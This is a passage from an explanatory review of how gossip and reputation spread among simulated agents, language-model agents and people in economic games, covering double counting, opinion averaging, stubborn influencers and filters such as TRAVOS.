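A report usually arrives without the informant's reason for making it. Suppose half of all deliveries fail. Half of the informants always tell the truth, and the other half always say that the delivery failed. Out of 100 reports, the truthful informants produce 25 of failure and 25 of success. The others produce 50 reports of failure, 25 of which are correct. Two thirds of the failure reports are therefore correct (50 out of 75), as are all of the success reports. A listener who knew each informant's type could believe the truthful ones completely and ignore the others.

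The simulation in *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* uses two sorts of informant, truthful and negative. Its 200 agents met in random pairs for 10,000 rounds, and each chose whether to cooperate or defect based on its rating of its partner. After meeting, agents told each other how recent partners had behaved. Truthful agents reported what had happened, as someone trying to protect the group might, while negative agents always reported a defection, as someone trying to discredit others might. At the start, agents cooperated about half the time. The results are averages over 100 runs.

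The study compared three ways of reacting to gossip. Agents could believe every report. They could guess the informant's motive and become more or less willing to cooperate with the informant, while still believing the report. Or they could keep a separate rating of the informant as a gossiper and use it only to decide how much weight to give its reports. The table shows how each approach affected cooperation.

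| Reaction to gossip | All informants truthful | All informants negative |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | Stays at about half | Collapses |
| Reward or punish the informant | Reaches 100% if agents mostly read motives correctly, collapses if they mostly misread them | Collapses if agents read any motives correctly, settles at about 35% if they read none correctly |
| Adjust the weight of the informant's reports | Stays at about half, however agents read motives | Stays at about half if agents always read motives correctly, collapses if they never do |

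Cooperation is a poor measure of how well informed these agents were. The rise to 100 per cent came from agents rewarding informants they considered honest. When agents simply believed the same truthful reports, cooperation stayed at about half, although less of it went to defectors as news spread. Similarly, a group in which everyone slandered everyone else cooperated more if nobody noticed the slander.

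More usefully, the study recommends that agents ignore reports from an informant who seems malicious but go on cooperating with it. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a slanderer adds another defection to the group, and if it has misread the motive, it punishes someone who was telling the truth. The separate rating limits the damage from both mistakes when informants are truthful, since agents that wrongly distrust them fall back on their own experience. It does not protect against a slanderer whom everyone believes to be honest.

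The model gives agents a fixed probability of recognising a motive correctly, but doesn't explain how they do it. Each agent keeps the same motive throughout. People have to infer motives from clues such as body language and the informant's relationship with the target, and the study cites evidence that they often get them wrong. A listener at the end of a chain of informants has even fewer clues, because it may never have met the one who started the story.

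### What happens to the wording

A complete report may lose its qualifications as it is retold. Suppose the workshop says that T was late with seven out of ten urgent orders last spring, but that the parts were good. This report contains four qualifications: how often T was late, that the orders were urgent, when it happened, and that the parts were good. If each retelling preserves each qualification with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all four survive five retellings is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

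Two experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots, examine what repeated retelling does to text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrows its method from research on human culture. A model receives a text, such as a story, and produces a new version, which becomes the input for the next step. The study looks for attractors, stable forms that different versions of a text converge on as small changes in the same direction add up.

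A listener can partly correct for random errors in retelling by comparing reports from separate chains, because each chain goes wrong in a different way. But if the chains have attractors, so that retelling pushes every version in the same direction, chains that started from different observations may end up with much the same distorted story, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly uses translation. Models translate a text repeatedly, each time from the previous output, and distortion builds up. The most complex of its three set-ups combines several languages and several models to examine how greater variety speeds up the distortion. The study concludes that some distortion is unavoidable, but that controlling the temperature and giving the model stricter instructions reduce it. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice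 of words, and stricter instructions leave the model less freedom to depart from the original.

These experiments are about text in general, and do not test whether an evaluation of an absent agent loses its qualifications. BLADE, trust alignment and the simulation of motives do deal with evaluations of agents, but their agents exchange numbers or fixed statements without rewording them. With retelling, "T was late with urgent orders last spring" would probably tend to become "T is unreliable", since the short version has no qualifications left to lose and should survive further retelling. This is a guess, and a story about a person's misconduct might just as easily gain invented details.

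A software agent can pass on all thirteen values of the laptop record exactly as it received them, so the hundredth agent to receive the record will still know that the buyer had asked for delivery within 14 days. If each agent instead passes on a language model's summary of what it has heard, the summaries can leave out details that the record was meant to preserve.

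## How repetition produces agreement without accuracy

When a report no longer names its evaluator, listeners cannot recognise it if they hear it again. If two people tell a buyer that T is unreliable, they may have dealt with T separately, or they may both be repeating one customer's story. In the second case the buyer has only one piece of evidence, but hears the same words as in the first.

### One bad experience, counted several times

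Suppose A buys a part from T and it arrives late. A tells B and C, and each of them tells D, who has never dealt with T. Both reports describe the same bad purchase, so by the counting formula D should rate T at (0 + 1) / (0 + 1 + 2), or 1/3. But D counts them as two bad purchases and arrives at 1/4. If five people had relayed A's story, D would have arrived at 1/7. Treating several reports of one observation as independent evidence is called double counting.

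It also makes D too sure of the result. The table uses Teacy and colleagues' confidence measure from the first section, again with a margin of 0.1.

| Copies of A's story that reach D | D's rating of T | D's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 89% |

An agent that stops asking around once its confidence reaches 50 per cent would stop after five copies, although all its evidence still comes from one purchase. The mistake also takes longer to correct. If D had counted the story once, one punctual delivery would bring T's score back to 1/2, but because D counted it five times, T must make five punctual deliveries.

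Giving more weight to a story that several people tell is reasonable in itself. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, cites evidence that people find gossip more credible when it comes from multiple independent sources. If T is punctual nine times in ten, one customer in ten will have a bad first purchase, but the chance that five particular customers all do is one in 100,000. Five independent complaints would be strong evidence against T. B and C look independent to D, but their story came from A, and both may have forgotten that.

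The story can also return to A. If D tells A that T is said to deliver late, A may mistake its own repeated complaint for confirmation, count a second bad purchase and lower its rating of T from 1/3 to 1/4.

This gets worse if agents pass on their running totals. Suppose A and B take turns reporting their totals, and each adds the other's total to its own. A starts with one bad purchase and B with none. B's total becomes 1, which raises A's to 2, which raises B's to 3 and A's to 5. After each reports once more, A counts 13 bad purchases and rates T at 1/15. The loop could not have started if the agents had passed on only first-hand evidence, since B had none.

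### Averaging the neighbours' opinions

Many models of opinion leave out counts and have agents average what they hear. The standard rule comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. If xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion of T in round t, agent i's next opinion is

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, and i's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. If every agent can reach every other through some chain of listeners, and all keep some weight on their own opinion, the group ends in complete agreement. The final opinion is a weighted average of the opinions that the agents started with. An agent has a large share in it if others give it a lot of weight, especially others who are influential themselves.

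An agent's influence on the final opinion does not depend on how much it knows. Suppose a dealer talks to four buyers, who talk only to the dealer. Everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each opinion they hear. The dealer then has 5/13 of the influence on the final opinion, and each buyer has 2/13. The dealer has bought from T once, and the part was late, so it starts at 0.33. One buyer has made 100 purchases from T, 90 of them good, and starts at 0.89. The other three know nothing about T and start at 0.5.

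The group settles on 0.50, though pooling all 101 purchases would have given 0.88. If the dealer and the experienced buyer swapped places, the group would settle on 0.63 from the same evidence.

The dealer's influence comes partly from double counting. In the first round, every buyer moves towards the dealer's opinion. In the second, the dealer hears four opinions already influenced by its own and treats them as new information. Economists call this failure to account for repetition "persuasion bias", a term from a 2003 paper by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel.

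Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, used DeGroot averaging in simulations of agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, ten agents gathered apples, which stopped growing back wherever the agents had eaten them all. Agents could also fire a beam that temporarily removed another agent from play. They formed opinions of the agents they could see and either kept these opinions private, averaged them with those of nearby agents, or averaged them across the whole group. Part of each agent's reward depended on the group's average opinion of it.

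Agents without reputations gathered about 50 apples each, while those with reputations gathered more than 110 under all three arrangements. Wider sharing made harvesting more sustainable. However, these results do not show that the opinions were accurate. An agent that saw no apples around it gave a bad mark to everyone in view, including any newcomer that had eaten nothing. Wu's "punishment accuracy" was highest when everyone shared opinions, but it is the proportion of beams that hit agents with a bad reputation, so a beam that hit a wrongly accused agent would count as accurate.

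### An agent that never changes its mind

Averaging assumes that every agent is willing to change its opinion. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent is not. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), an announcement from the German science news service idw, Abedini compares the problem to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone that you make noise at night, even though the others disagree at first.

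If all the others average the opinions they hear, they converge on the neighbour's opinion. Suppose they each give that opinion a weight of only 10 per cent and divide the rest among themselves. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining gap between their average opinion and the neighbour's, leaving about a third of the original gap after ten rounds and 4 per cent after thirty. This happens even if the neighbour has no evidence or special standing, as long as it keeps repeating the same opinion and stays connected to the group.

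The researchers then made the other agents somewhat stubborn too, using the Friedkin-Johnsen model from social science. In this model, agents still mix what they hear with their current opinion, but their starting opinion also keeps pulling them back. Once opinions settle, each ordinary agent's final opinion is a weighted average of what others say, with weight ψ, and its own starting opinion, with weight 1 − ψ. The original stubborn agent no longer brings the others all the way to its opinion, but it may still have far more than its share of influence.

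The table applies the researchers' formulas to a group of six agents in which each agent gives its neighbours equal weight. If all six had equal influence, each would contribute 17 per cent of the group's average final opinion.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Its share if ψ = 0.5 | Its share if ψ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, with the others talking only to it | 58% | 83% |
| In a group where everyone talks to everyone | 31% | 54% |
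| At the edge, talking only to the agent at the centre | 23% | 40% |

Misinformation therefore spreads best when the group is small, the other members are easily influenced, and the source is central or attracts more attention than others do. If everyone talks to everyone and divides their attention equally, adding members shrinks the stubborn agent's share towards zero. But if the stubborn agent always holds a fifth of everyone's attention, its share stays above 44 per cent at ψ = 0.8, however large the group becomes. A larger group also gives little protection against a stubborn agent at the centre, whose share never falls below ψ.

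Abedini and colleagues found that this model closely matched how groups of language-model agents changed their answers over several rounds of discussion. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on that result and describes the group's answer as a weighted combination of the agents' initial beliefs. Such a group can be more accurate than a typical member because individual errors may cancel out. But if every agent starts out too harsh on T, the group will stay too harsh however long this kind of discussion continues.

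The formulas apply equally to a stubborn agent that is right. If the buyer with 100 purchases refused to change its opinion, the group would end up with a more accurate opinion of T. Making everyone more stubborn protects against a liar, but it also makes the group slower to learn from its best-informed agent. The researchers acknowledge that stubborn agents also have trouble reaching agreement.

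### When disagreement does the damage

In the donation game, a lack of agreement can be more harmful than the agreement described so far. The previous section described how three justified refusals split a group because only half of it knew that B had cheated. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, examined this problem for the "leading eight", a set of norms that earlier research had found could sustain cooperation, assuming everyone agreed about who was good. When agents formed their own opinions and sometimes misperceived what they saw, most of the eight failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation.

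A single misjudgement can start such a split. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that the first disagreement may also arise because the observers saw different interactions.

Researchers had often assumed that gossip would resolve such disagreements. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip this would take. Their agents follow one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only recipients they consider good. Those who follow the third are called discriminators. Each agent judges every donor on one randomly chosen act, with a small chance of error. The agents then gossip, and they repeat both steps until reputations stabilize. Over a longer period, agents copy the most successful strategies.

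Most of the analysis uses a norm called stern judging. A donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Disagreement is especially harmful under this norm because an observer who thinks W is bad will condemn X for helping W. When agents do not gossip, a group of discriminators ends up considering only half of its members good, and agents that never help take over.

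The model has two forms of gossip:

- In peer gossip, every agent picks another at random in each round and adopts its opinion of the target. After T rounds in a group of N, the chance that two agents disagree about the target has fallen to e^(−T/N) of what it was.
- In single-source gossip, one randomly chosen agent serves as the source. Each of the others adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own. The chance of disagreement falls to 1 − Q² of what it was.

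T rounds of peer gossip in a group of N are mathematically equivalent to a chance Q of consulting the source when T/N = −log(1 − Q²). In a group of 100, one round raises agreement as much as a 10 per cent chance of consulting the source, and 100 rounds raise it as much as a chance of about 80 per cent.

### How much gossip cooperation needs

Kawakatsu and colleagues derived a formula for the minimum amount of gossip that discriminators need to resist agents who never help. The table shows the results for a group of 100 in which 2 per cent of judgements are wrong and 2 per cent of intended acts of help fail.

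| Benefit of help divided by its cost | Rounds of peer gossip needed | Or chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 24% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% |
| 2 | 34 | 54% |
| 1.2 | 82 | 75% |

When help is worth five times what the helper gives up, twelve rounds of gossip are enough to sustain cooperation, though they reduce disagreement by only about 11 per cent. A small reduction in disagreement can therefore decide whether cooperation survives. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same threshold from a more general framework.

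Twelve rounds still require each agent to collect nearly 1,200 opinions between one set of observations and the next, because it has to consult someone twelve times about each of the other 99 agents. A group of 1,000 would need 120 rounds. With a single source, one consultation in three is enough whatever the size of the group. A central source therefore produces agreement with far fewer consultations, but everyone who consults it also copies its mistakes.

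Neither form of gossip makes opinions more accurate while it is going on. Suppose T deserves a good reputation, and 60 out of 100 agents think T is good. If all 100 copy one another's opinions at random until they agree, there is a 60 per cent chance that they all end up thinking T is good and a 40 per cent chance that they all end up thinking T is bad. On average, 60 agents are right, just as before. A simple majority vote before the copying began would have given the right answer.

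However, reputations improve over repeated cycles of observation and gossip. The equations give an average of about 70 per cent good opinions among discriminators with 40 rounds of gossip per cycle in a group of 100, and about 96 per cent if gossip continues until everyone agrees. All these agents follow the same cooperative strategy, so the higher figure is also fairer. Agreement helps because observers judge a donor's conduct by the recipient's reputation. Once donor and observer share an opinion of the recipient, even a mistaken one, the observer no longer condemns the donor for acting on it. Agreement about T doesn't help a buyer in this way, because opinions of T don't affect whether the parts arrive on time.

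Agreement within separate groups may not be enough to sustain cooperation. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into gossip groups, where help gives the recipient twice what the donor gives up. As the number of groups grows, average reputations fall quickly, and cooperation can break down under stern judging, though it can survive with more groups if agents deal mainly with members of their own. Under simple standing, the more lenient norm from the previous section, helping a bad recipient does not harm the donor's reputation, and cooperation survives any number of groups.

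### Gossip that changes on the way

In the basic model, agents copy opinions perfectly. Kawakatsu and colleagues also studied a version in which each copy has a small chance of flipping the opinion from "good" to "bad" or the reverse. If both errors are equally likely, the group needs more gossip to keep cooperation stable. Even endless gossip is then less effective than public information, because errors keep creating new disagreements.

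Copying errors that all go in one direction add up quickly. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents think well of T, and one in fifty copies of a good opinion turns it into a bad one, while bad opinions are always copied correctly. On average, about 47 agents think well of T after 12 rounds, and about 8 do after 100. T's behaviour has not changed, but an agent that hears bad opinions of T from several others cannot tell that.

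Yet biased gossip can make cooperation more stable than accurate gossip does. A bias towards good reports reduced the amount of gossip needed for stable cooperation under all three norms in the study. Under stern judging, a strong bias towards bad reports could do the same when errors were frequent, because it also made agents' opinions agree. Stability here means only that agents who never help cannot take over. Discriminators still refuse to help anyone they consider bad, so a group with a strong bias towards bad reports could be stable without its members helping one another much.

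Other research finds that accuracy matters more. Stanford University (2024) reports on a model by Michele Gelfand's team in which cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate. Gossip in that model also deters selfishness, since agents worry about what others will say of them. This deterrent works only if selfish agents are more likely than others to get a bad reputation, because otherwise agents have no reason to behave well. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* likewise argues that explanations linking gossip to cooperation are valid only if gossip contains real information.

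### When inaccurate gossip is better than experience

Even poor information may be better than none. Mitchell, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *On the reliability of unreliable information*, argue that the value of information depends on both its accuracy and its relevance, meaning whether the agent needs it for the task at hand. Perfect knowledge of one seller doesn't help a buyer choose between two others.

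Suppose a buyer has to judge 100 sellers, half of them good. It knows 10 from experience and guesses about the rest, so it judges 10 + 45 = 55 correctly on average. Another buyer has no experience but has heard gossip about 90 of the sellers, and the gossip is right 70 per cent of the time. If it guesses about the other 10, it gets 63 + 5 = 68 right. The gossip would have to be wrong about 44 per cent of the time before experience alone did as well. A buyer that used experience for the 10 sellers it knew and gossip for the other 90 would get 73 right.

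Mitchell and colleagues tested their argument in three simulations of the donation game. In the first, agents sometimes did not know a recipient's reputation and assumed it was good. Cooperation survived even when agents often lacked this information, as long as recipients gained much more from help than donors gave up. This simulation tested only missing information, though, and false information could do more harm.

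The second simulation introduced errors in transmission and varied how fast gossip spread. Faster gossip could sustain cooperation even at levels of inaccuracy that prevented slower gossip from doing so. Faster gossip reaches more agents before they have to decide whether to help someone.

The third compared gossip with personal experience when agents had limited lifespans. Experience did better than very inaccurate gossip if agents lived long enough to meet the same partners repeatedly. With shorter lives, the gossipers could do better, because an agent relying on experience might die before it could use what it had learned. The same reasoning would apply to a market where sellers come and go quickly.

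These results support using unreliable gossip, but counting each report only once. In the 100-seller example, the second buyer does well by acting on reports that are right 70 per cent of the time. If it hears each report five times and treats the copies as independent, it still judges 68 sellers correctly but becomes far too sure of all its judgements, including the roughly 27 that gossip got wrong. It might then pay a large sum in advance to a seller it should have tried with a small order.

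### Agents that cannot remember who told them what

An agent could avoid much of this by remembering every conversation, but memory is limited. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) studied agents that keep only summaries of what they hear. The agents talk in pairs, and they discuss only how honest a particular agent is, who may be absent or one of the two speakers. All the agents want to be thought honest. Each tells the truth with its own fixed probability, and when it lies, it may try to improve a friend's reputation or damage an enemy's.

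An agent stores its opinion of another as two numbers, which work roughly like counts of honest and dishonest statements. The buyer's counts of good and bad purchases are the same kind of summary. Such a summary saves space, but it doesn't record what each report contributed. If D discovers that B is a liar, it can distrust B in future, but it cannot remove the effect of B's earlier reports from its opinion of T.

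The agents have few reliable clues to honesty. They know when they are lying themselves, and most of them "blush" in 10 per cent of their lies, which gives them away. Otherwise, listeners judge a statement largely by the speaker's reputation and by how close the statement is to what they already believe. Liars exploit this by keeping track of what a listener seems to believe and repeating it with slight changes. An honest agent's surprising news may therefore look more like a lie than the liar's report does.

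Enßlin and colleagues attribute several effects to the information that agents lose when they summarise. These include echo chambers, self-deception, deceivers who benefit from one another, and group opinions that freeze. Counting reports could by itself explain some of the freezing. An agent with two reports about T will change its opinion noticeably after a third, but one with 200 will hardly react to another, even if all 200 come from a few observations.

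The researchers caution that some effects may be artefacts of how they built the model. Their agents could also talk only about honesty and had hardly any way to check it, whereas buyers can at least place an order and see when it arrives.

### Agreeing and being right

The same mistake would harm a group of donors and a group of buyers differently. Suppose everyone wrongly believes that T is a cheat. In the donation game, T suffers most of the harm. The others refuse to help T, think no worse of one another for refusing, and keep cooperating with one another. They might well be worse off if half of them knew the truth, because each half would then condemn the other for how it treated T. In a market where T is the only good seller, the mistake hurts every buyer, and it would be far better if half of them knew the truth than if none did.

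Disagreement is also useful to buyers because it produces new evidence. Buyers who still trust T place orders and find out whether the parts arrive on time. Once everyone agrees that T is unreliable, nobody orders, so no new evidence can correct them if they are wrong. False praise is easier to correct because it brings a bad seller more customers and therefore more complaints.

Wu suggests that something similar happened to the apple gatherers. The apples were less evenly distributed when opinions reached the whole group, possibly because everyone targeted agents with bad reputations. Those agents would then spend more time out of play and have fewer chances to improve their reputations. This is another reason to be cautious about Sim-Norm's rule that agents should pass on bad news even when it is uncertain.

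## What people do with gossip when they also have direct evidence

Agents in a simulation weigh gossip by whatever rule the researcher gives them, but people decide for themselves how to weigh it. A few laboratory experiments have given participants both the facts about another player and someone's opinion of those facts.

### A comment beside a complete record

*Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (Sommerfeld, 2008) describes an experiment that Sommerfeld, Krambeck, Semmann and Milinski published in 2007. In groups of nine, 126 biology students played a version of the donation game for real money. Each started with €10, and in each round a donor could give up €1.25 so that another player received €2. Donors could usually see that player's earlier decisions, and they tended to help those who had helped others.

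In two later rounds, donors saw six of the recipient's past decisions together with a comment such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". The researchers had picked the comments in advance but presented them as gossip from another player. They told donors that the gossip was about exactly the decisions on the screen. The record was the same in both rounds, but one comment was positive and the other negative. Since the comments added no facts, the researchers predicted that donors would ignore them.

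With a record and no comment, 62 per cent of donors had given. This rose to 75 per cent when the comment was positive and fell to 50 per cent when it was negative. Between the two rounds with comments, 44 per cent of donors changed their decision, and 79 per cent of these followed the gossip, giving after praise and refusing after criticism. That is about 35 per cent of all donors, while 9 per cent did the opposite. Some donors probably changed their minds for reasons other than the gossip. If they did so equally often in both directions, the gossip changed the decisions of about a quarter of the donors (35 − 9 = 26 per cent).

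In rounds without comments, each additional act of help on a recipient's record raised the share of donors who gave by 8.6 percentage points. Replacing a negative comment with a positive one therefore raised that share about as much as three more acts of help out of six.

Gossip had less effect when donors saw only a comment written by an actual player. The share who gave rose from about 48 per cent for recipients who had never helped to 60 per cent for those who always had. When donors saw the record instead, the share rose from 27 to 79 per cent. Comments were limited to 50 characters, and much of their meaning got lost. When writers and readers rated the same comment from 1 to 7, the writers' ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in the readers' ratings. The researchers' own comments were much blunter, which may be why they had more influence.

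In two other rounds, donors saw real gossip about the recipient and an invented comment about the gossip's author. Whether this comment was positive or negative made no significant difference. Sommerfeld suggests that donors may have had too much to keep in mind, or that people don't expect generous players to be more honest gossips. If the second explanation is right, the donors were reasonable, since a good seller may also be a poor informant. People do seem to respond to clues about honesty. Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, found that people believed gossip less when the gossiper and the target were competitors. *Trust tangles* (2026) cites evidence that even children consider the gossiper's reputation when gossip conflicts with their own experience.

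### Several comments instead of one

*Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) tested whether a misleading comment does less harm among several others. In the study, 132 students played in groups of twelve. Each donor met the same recipient three times without knowing it, and saw the recipient's record, one player's comment on it, or three players' comments. The table shows the share of donors who gave, according to the lines the researchers fitted to their results.

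| What the donor saw | Recipient had helped once in six rounds | Recipient had helped six times |
|---|---|---|
| The record | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Donors who read three comments distinguished most sharply between generous and ungenerous recipients. According to Sommerfeld and colleagues, the recipient's record explained 98 per cent of the variation in giving among these donors, but only 46 per cent among donors who saw the record itself. These figures describe six group averages, though, and individual decisions varied much more. People also seem unlikely to learn more about a record from three short comments than from reading it, so part of the difference may be chance. The researchers suggest that donors may have found it easier to adopt other people's judgement, or may not have wanted to stand out from the group.

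The researchers also showed donors mixtures of invented comments, this time without a record. With one positive and one negative comment, 47 per cent gave. Two negative and one positive reduced this to 32 per cent, while two positive and one negative raised it to 71 per cent. A single comment, whether accurate or misleading, therefore has little influence when most of the others contradict it.

In the rounds with real gossip, the three comments were independent, since each writer had seen the recipient's record and commented on it separately. Donors in this experiment never saw three versions of one person's opinion, so it is unclear whether they would have avoided double counting. The writers also knew the recipient's complete record, whereas everyday gossips have usually seen only part of what someone has done. Sommerfeld and colleagues say that the case of several comments based on incomplete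 information still needs testing.

### Gossip that people have to remember

Donors in these experiments could see the gossip when they decided. Abel (2025), in *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, studied people who had to remember what others had told them. In three online experiments with 90, 90 and 180 participants, groups of three saw pictures of players who either cooperated with them or cheated them. Each participant saw 24 players, some of whom the other two did not see. Some groups then worked together to identify the cooperators and cheats, while participants in the other groups worked alone. Finally, everyone decided privately whether to cooperate with each player.

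Participants cooperated more with players who had cooperated with them than with cheats or strangers. But talking to other group members didn't help them deal with players whom only those members had met. In the second experiment, groups that worked together correctly identified 71 per cent of the players, compared with 47 per cent for people working alone. Yet when group members later met a player who had cheated someone else in their group, they still treated that player much like a stranger.

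This is compatible with the earlier experiments. Abel's participants had to connect what they had heard with one face among dozens, after several minutes of unrelated puzzles. Gossip may strongly influence people while they are reading it but have very little effect on those who heard it a while ago and never met the target.

### How accurate gossip has to be

In *Will any gossip do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2018) used a trust game, in which gossip can make or lose money for the person who relies on it. Their 288 participants played in groups of twelve, half as investors and half as agents. In each of 15 rounds, an investor received 10 units and could send any number of them to an agent. The experimenters multiplied this amount by three or six, depending on the agent's type, and the agent decided how much to return. The investor then reported what the agent had done. There were four versions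 of the game, each with 72 participants:

| What investors learned about their next agent | Amount sent to agents | Share that agents returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowest by the last five rounds | Lowest |
| An accurate summary of the agent's last round | Higher by the last five rounds | About twice as high |
| The previous investor's report | As high as with accurate summaries | About twice as high |
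| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting a report about another agent | Not clearly higher than with no information | Between the first and third versions |

About a fifth of the investors' reports contained an inaccuracy, close to the rate that had damaged cooperation in earlier simulations. Yet investors who received gossip sent as much as those who received accurate summaries. Early in the game, they responded less than half as strongly as the other investors to information about an agent's trustworthiness, but they relied on it more as the game went on. Agents who were gossiped about returned as much as agents whose behaviour the experimenters reported accurately, perhaps because they overestimated how much attention investors paid to the gossip.

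When half of the reports could be about the wrong agent, investors did not come to rely on them more. According to the abstract, there was more trust with this gossip than with none, but the detailed results show no statistically significant difference in the amounts sent after the first five rounds. Agents still returned more than they did without gossip. Gossip can therefore improve its targets' behaviour even when it is too inaccurate to help anyone choose between them. The experiment does not show where between these two levels of inaccuracy gossip stops supporting trust.

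Fehr and Sutter (2019), in *Gossip and the efficiency of interactions*, studied a trust game in which a third person watched the players and could send unverifiable messages. Both trust and trustworthiness increased, but a large part of the increase came simply from being watched.

### Why people send inaccurate gossip

Gossip may have done so little damage in the trust game because of the kind of lies people told. Among investors who admitted lying, 53 per cent said they had exaggerated to punish untrustworthy agents, and 26 per cent had exaggerated to reward trustworthy ones. Only 16 per cent had lied to compete with other investors. When an agent returned a tenth or less of what it had received, investors made it look worse than it was in 31 per cent of reports, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for other agents. Exaggerating how little such an agent returned is inaccurate, but it still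 steers the next investor away from that agent.

Investors had no financial reason to lie, however. When the same researchers later made participants compete, gossipers lied twice as often, though still mainly to help the people they were telling, according to Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022). Their paper, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, used a simulation to study more selfish gossip. Agents relied either on their own encounters alone or on gossip as well. "Pro-social" gossipers reported truthfully how their last partner had behaved. "Pro-self" gossipers always said that the partner had defected, while "emotion-venting" gossipers reported real defections but kept quiet about cooperation.

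Agents met at random and at first cooperated about half the time. Compared with first-hand information alone, pro-social gossip made no difference to cooperation, and the other two kinds reduced it. The emotion-venting agents never lied, but they reduced cooperation by leaving out good news. Truthful gossip increased cooperation if most agents were inclined to cooperate and reduced it if most were not, because it gave everyone more of the news they were already getting. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25 per cent to 85–90 per cent, whatever kind of gossip they heard.

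These agents believed everything they heard, so the simulation shows what selfish gossip can do to listeners who never question it. The participants in the trust game, by contrast, relied less on reports they knew might be about someone else.

Testori and colleagues also say that people in the 2008 experiment cooperated more when they had gossip than when they saw the record. But the fitted lines show that donors gave less often with gossip, except when they read three comments about someone who had helped all six times.

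### Mistake, useful opinion or social norm

It is hard to call the 2007 donors mistaken, because their game had no right answer. Recipients could never repay them, so helping a generous player cost a donor the same €1.25 as helping a miser. Following the gossip didn't protect a donor's reputation either, because later players saw only whether the donor had given. Refusing a "nasty miser" looked as bad as refusing anyone else. Sommerfeld suggests that people are used to relying on gossip because they can seldom observe others directly. If so, the donors may have been following a sensible habit that had no use in this game.

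The comment may also have helped donors interpret the record. A donor who sees that someone helped in three rounds out of six may not know whether that is generous by the group's standards, and another player's reaction can help them judge. If so, comments should have a strong effect when the record is mixed and almost none when the recipient has always helped or always refused. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of comments on the two kinds of record.

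A trust game can show whether following gossip is a mistake, because investors earn more if they judge agents well. In Fonseca and Peters' experiment, investors who heard that an agent had returned more than a fifth of what it received did best by sending 9 or 10 units, which earned them 80 to 100 per cent more than sending nothing. Believing the gossip was therefore profitable, but these investors had no record to compare it with. If investors also saw an accurate record and lost money by following a comment that contradicted it, they would be making a mistake.

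Experiments on advice offer ways to detect a social norm. In *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018), participants estimated where a target had appeared on a screen and could revise their estimate after seeing a partner's. They took more advice from partners who took theirs, but not when they thought the partner was a computer. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) found that people whose judgement had been endorsed by one partner relied more on a different partner's judgement, even though this made them less accurate and cost them money. The effect was weaker when they did not expect to meet their partners again.

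The same methods would work for gossip. Researchers could tell some donors that a computer had written the comment, and others that it had been picked at random. If the comment affected only donors who thought a person had written it, they were probably responding to that person's judgement or to a norm. If it also affected donors who knew it had been picked at random, those donors were making a mistake.

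The experiments also leave out much of what happens when people gossip in everyday life. Donors and investors were anonymous, could not ask the informant what had happened, and could not learn over time whose gossip to trust. In Sommerfeld's game, donors also could not tell whether a recipient had refused someone for a good reason. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people use such information when they have it, according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026). Letting people talk freely would be more realistic, but it changes more than the information they have. In a game described in Neuroscience News' *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn’t All Bad?*, cooperation declined less when players could chat privately, but the players also grew closer as they talked.

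Donors also read about how the recipient had treated others, which is different from being helped or cheated oneself. Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013), in *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, found that the effect of one kind of information depends on the other. With only €1.25 at stake, donors had little reason to think hard about a comment. A buyer about to pay a large deposit might study a seller's record more carefully, but would rarely have one as complete as the six decisions donors saw.

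## Filtering reports that cannot be checked

A software agent that hears from the same informants repeatedly can learn whose gossip to trust, unlike the donors and investors in these experiments. It can't verify a new report about a seller it has never tried, but it can check how accurate the informant's earlier reports were, or how well the new one fits what it already believes. Designers have built filters based on both ideas.

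### Discounting a report by the informant's record

TRAVOS, the source of the confidence measure in the first section, uses an informant's record to estimate how likely she is to be accurate. Suppose Ada tells a buyer that T has made eight good deliveries and two bad ones, which gives T a rating of 0.75. Teacy and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands. With five equal bands, this rating falls between 0.6 and 0.8. The buyer looks up every purchase it made after Ada had given a seller a rating in that band, whoever the seller was. If her ratings are accurate, 60 to 80 per cent of those purchases should have gone well. The buyer draws a beta curve from the actual outcomes, and the area under the curve between 0.6 and 0.8 is the probability, ρ, that Ada is accurate.

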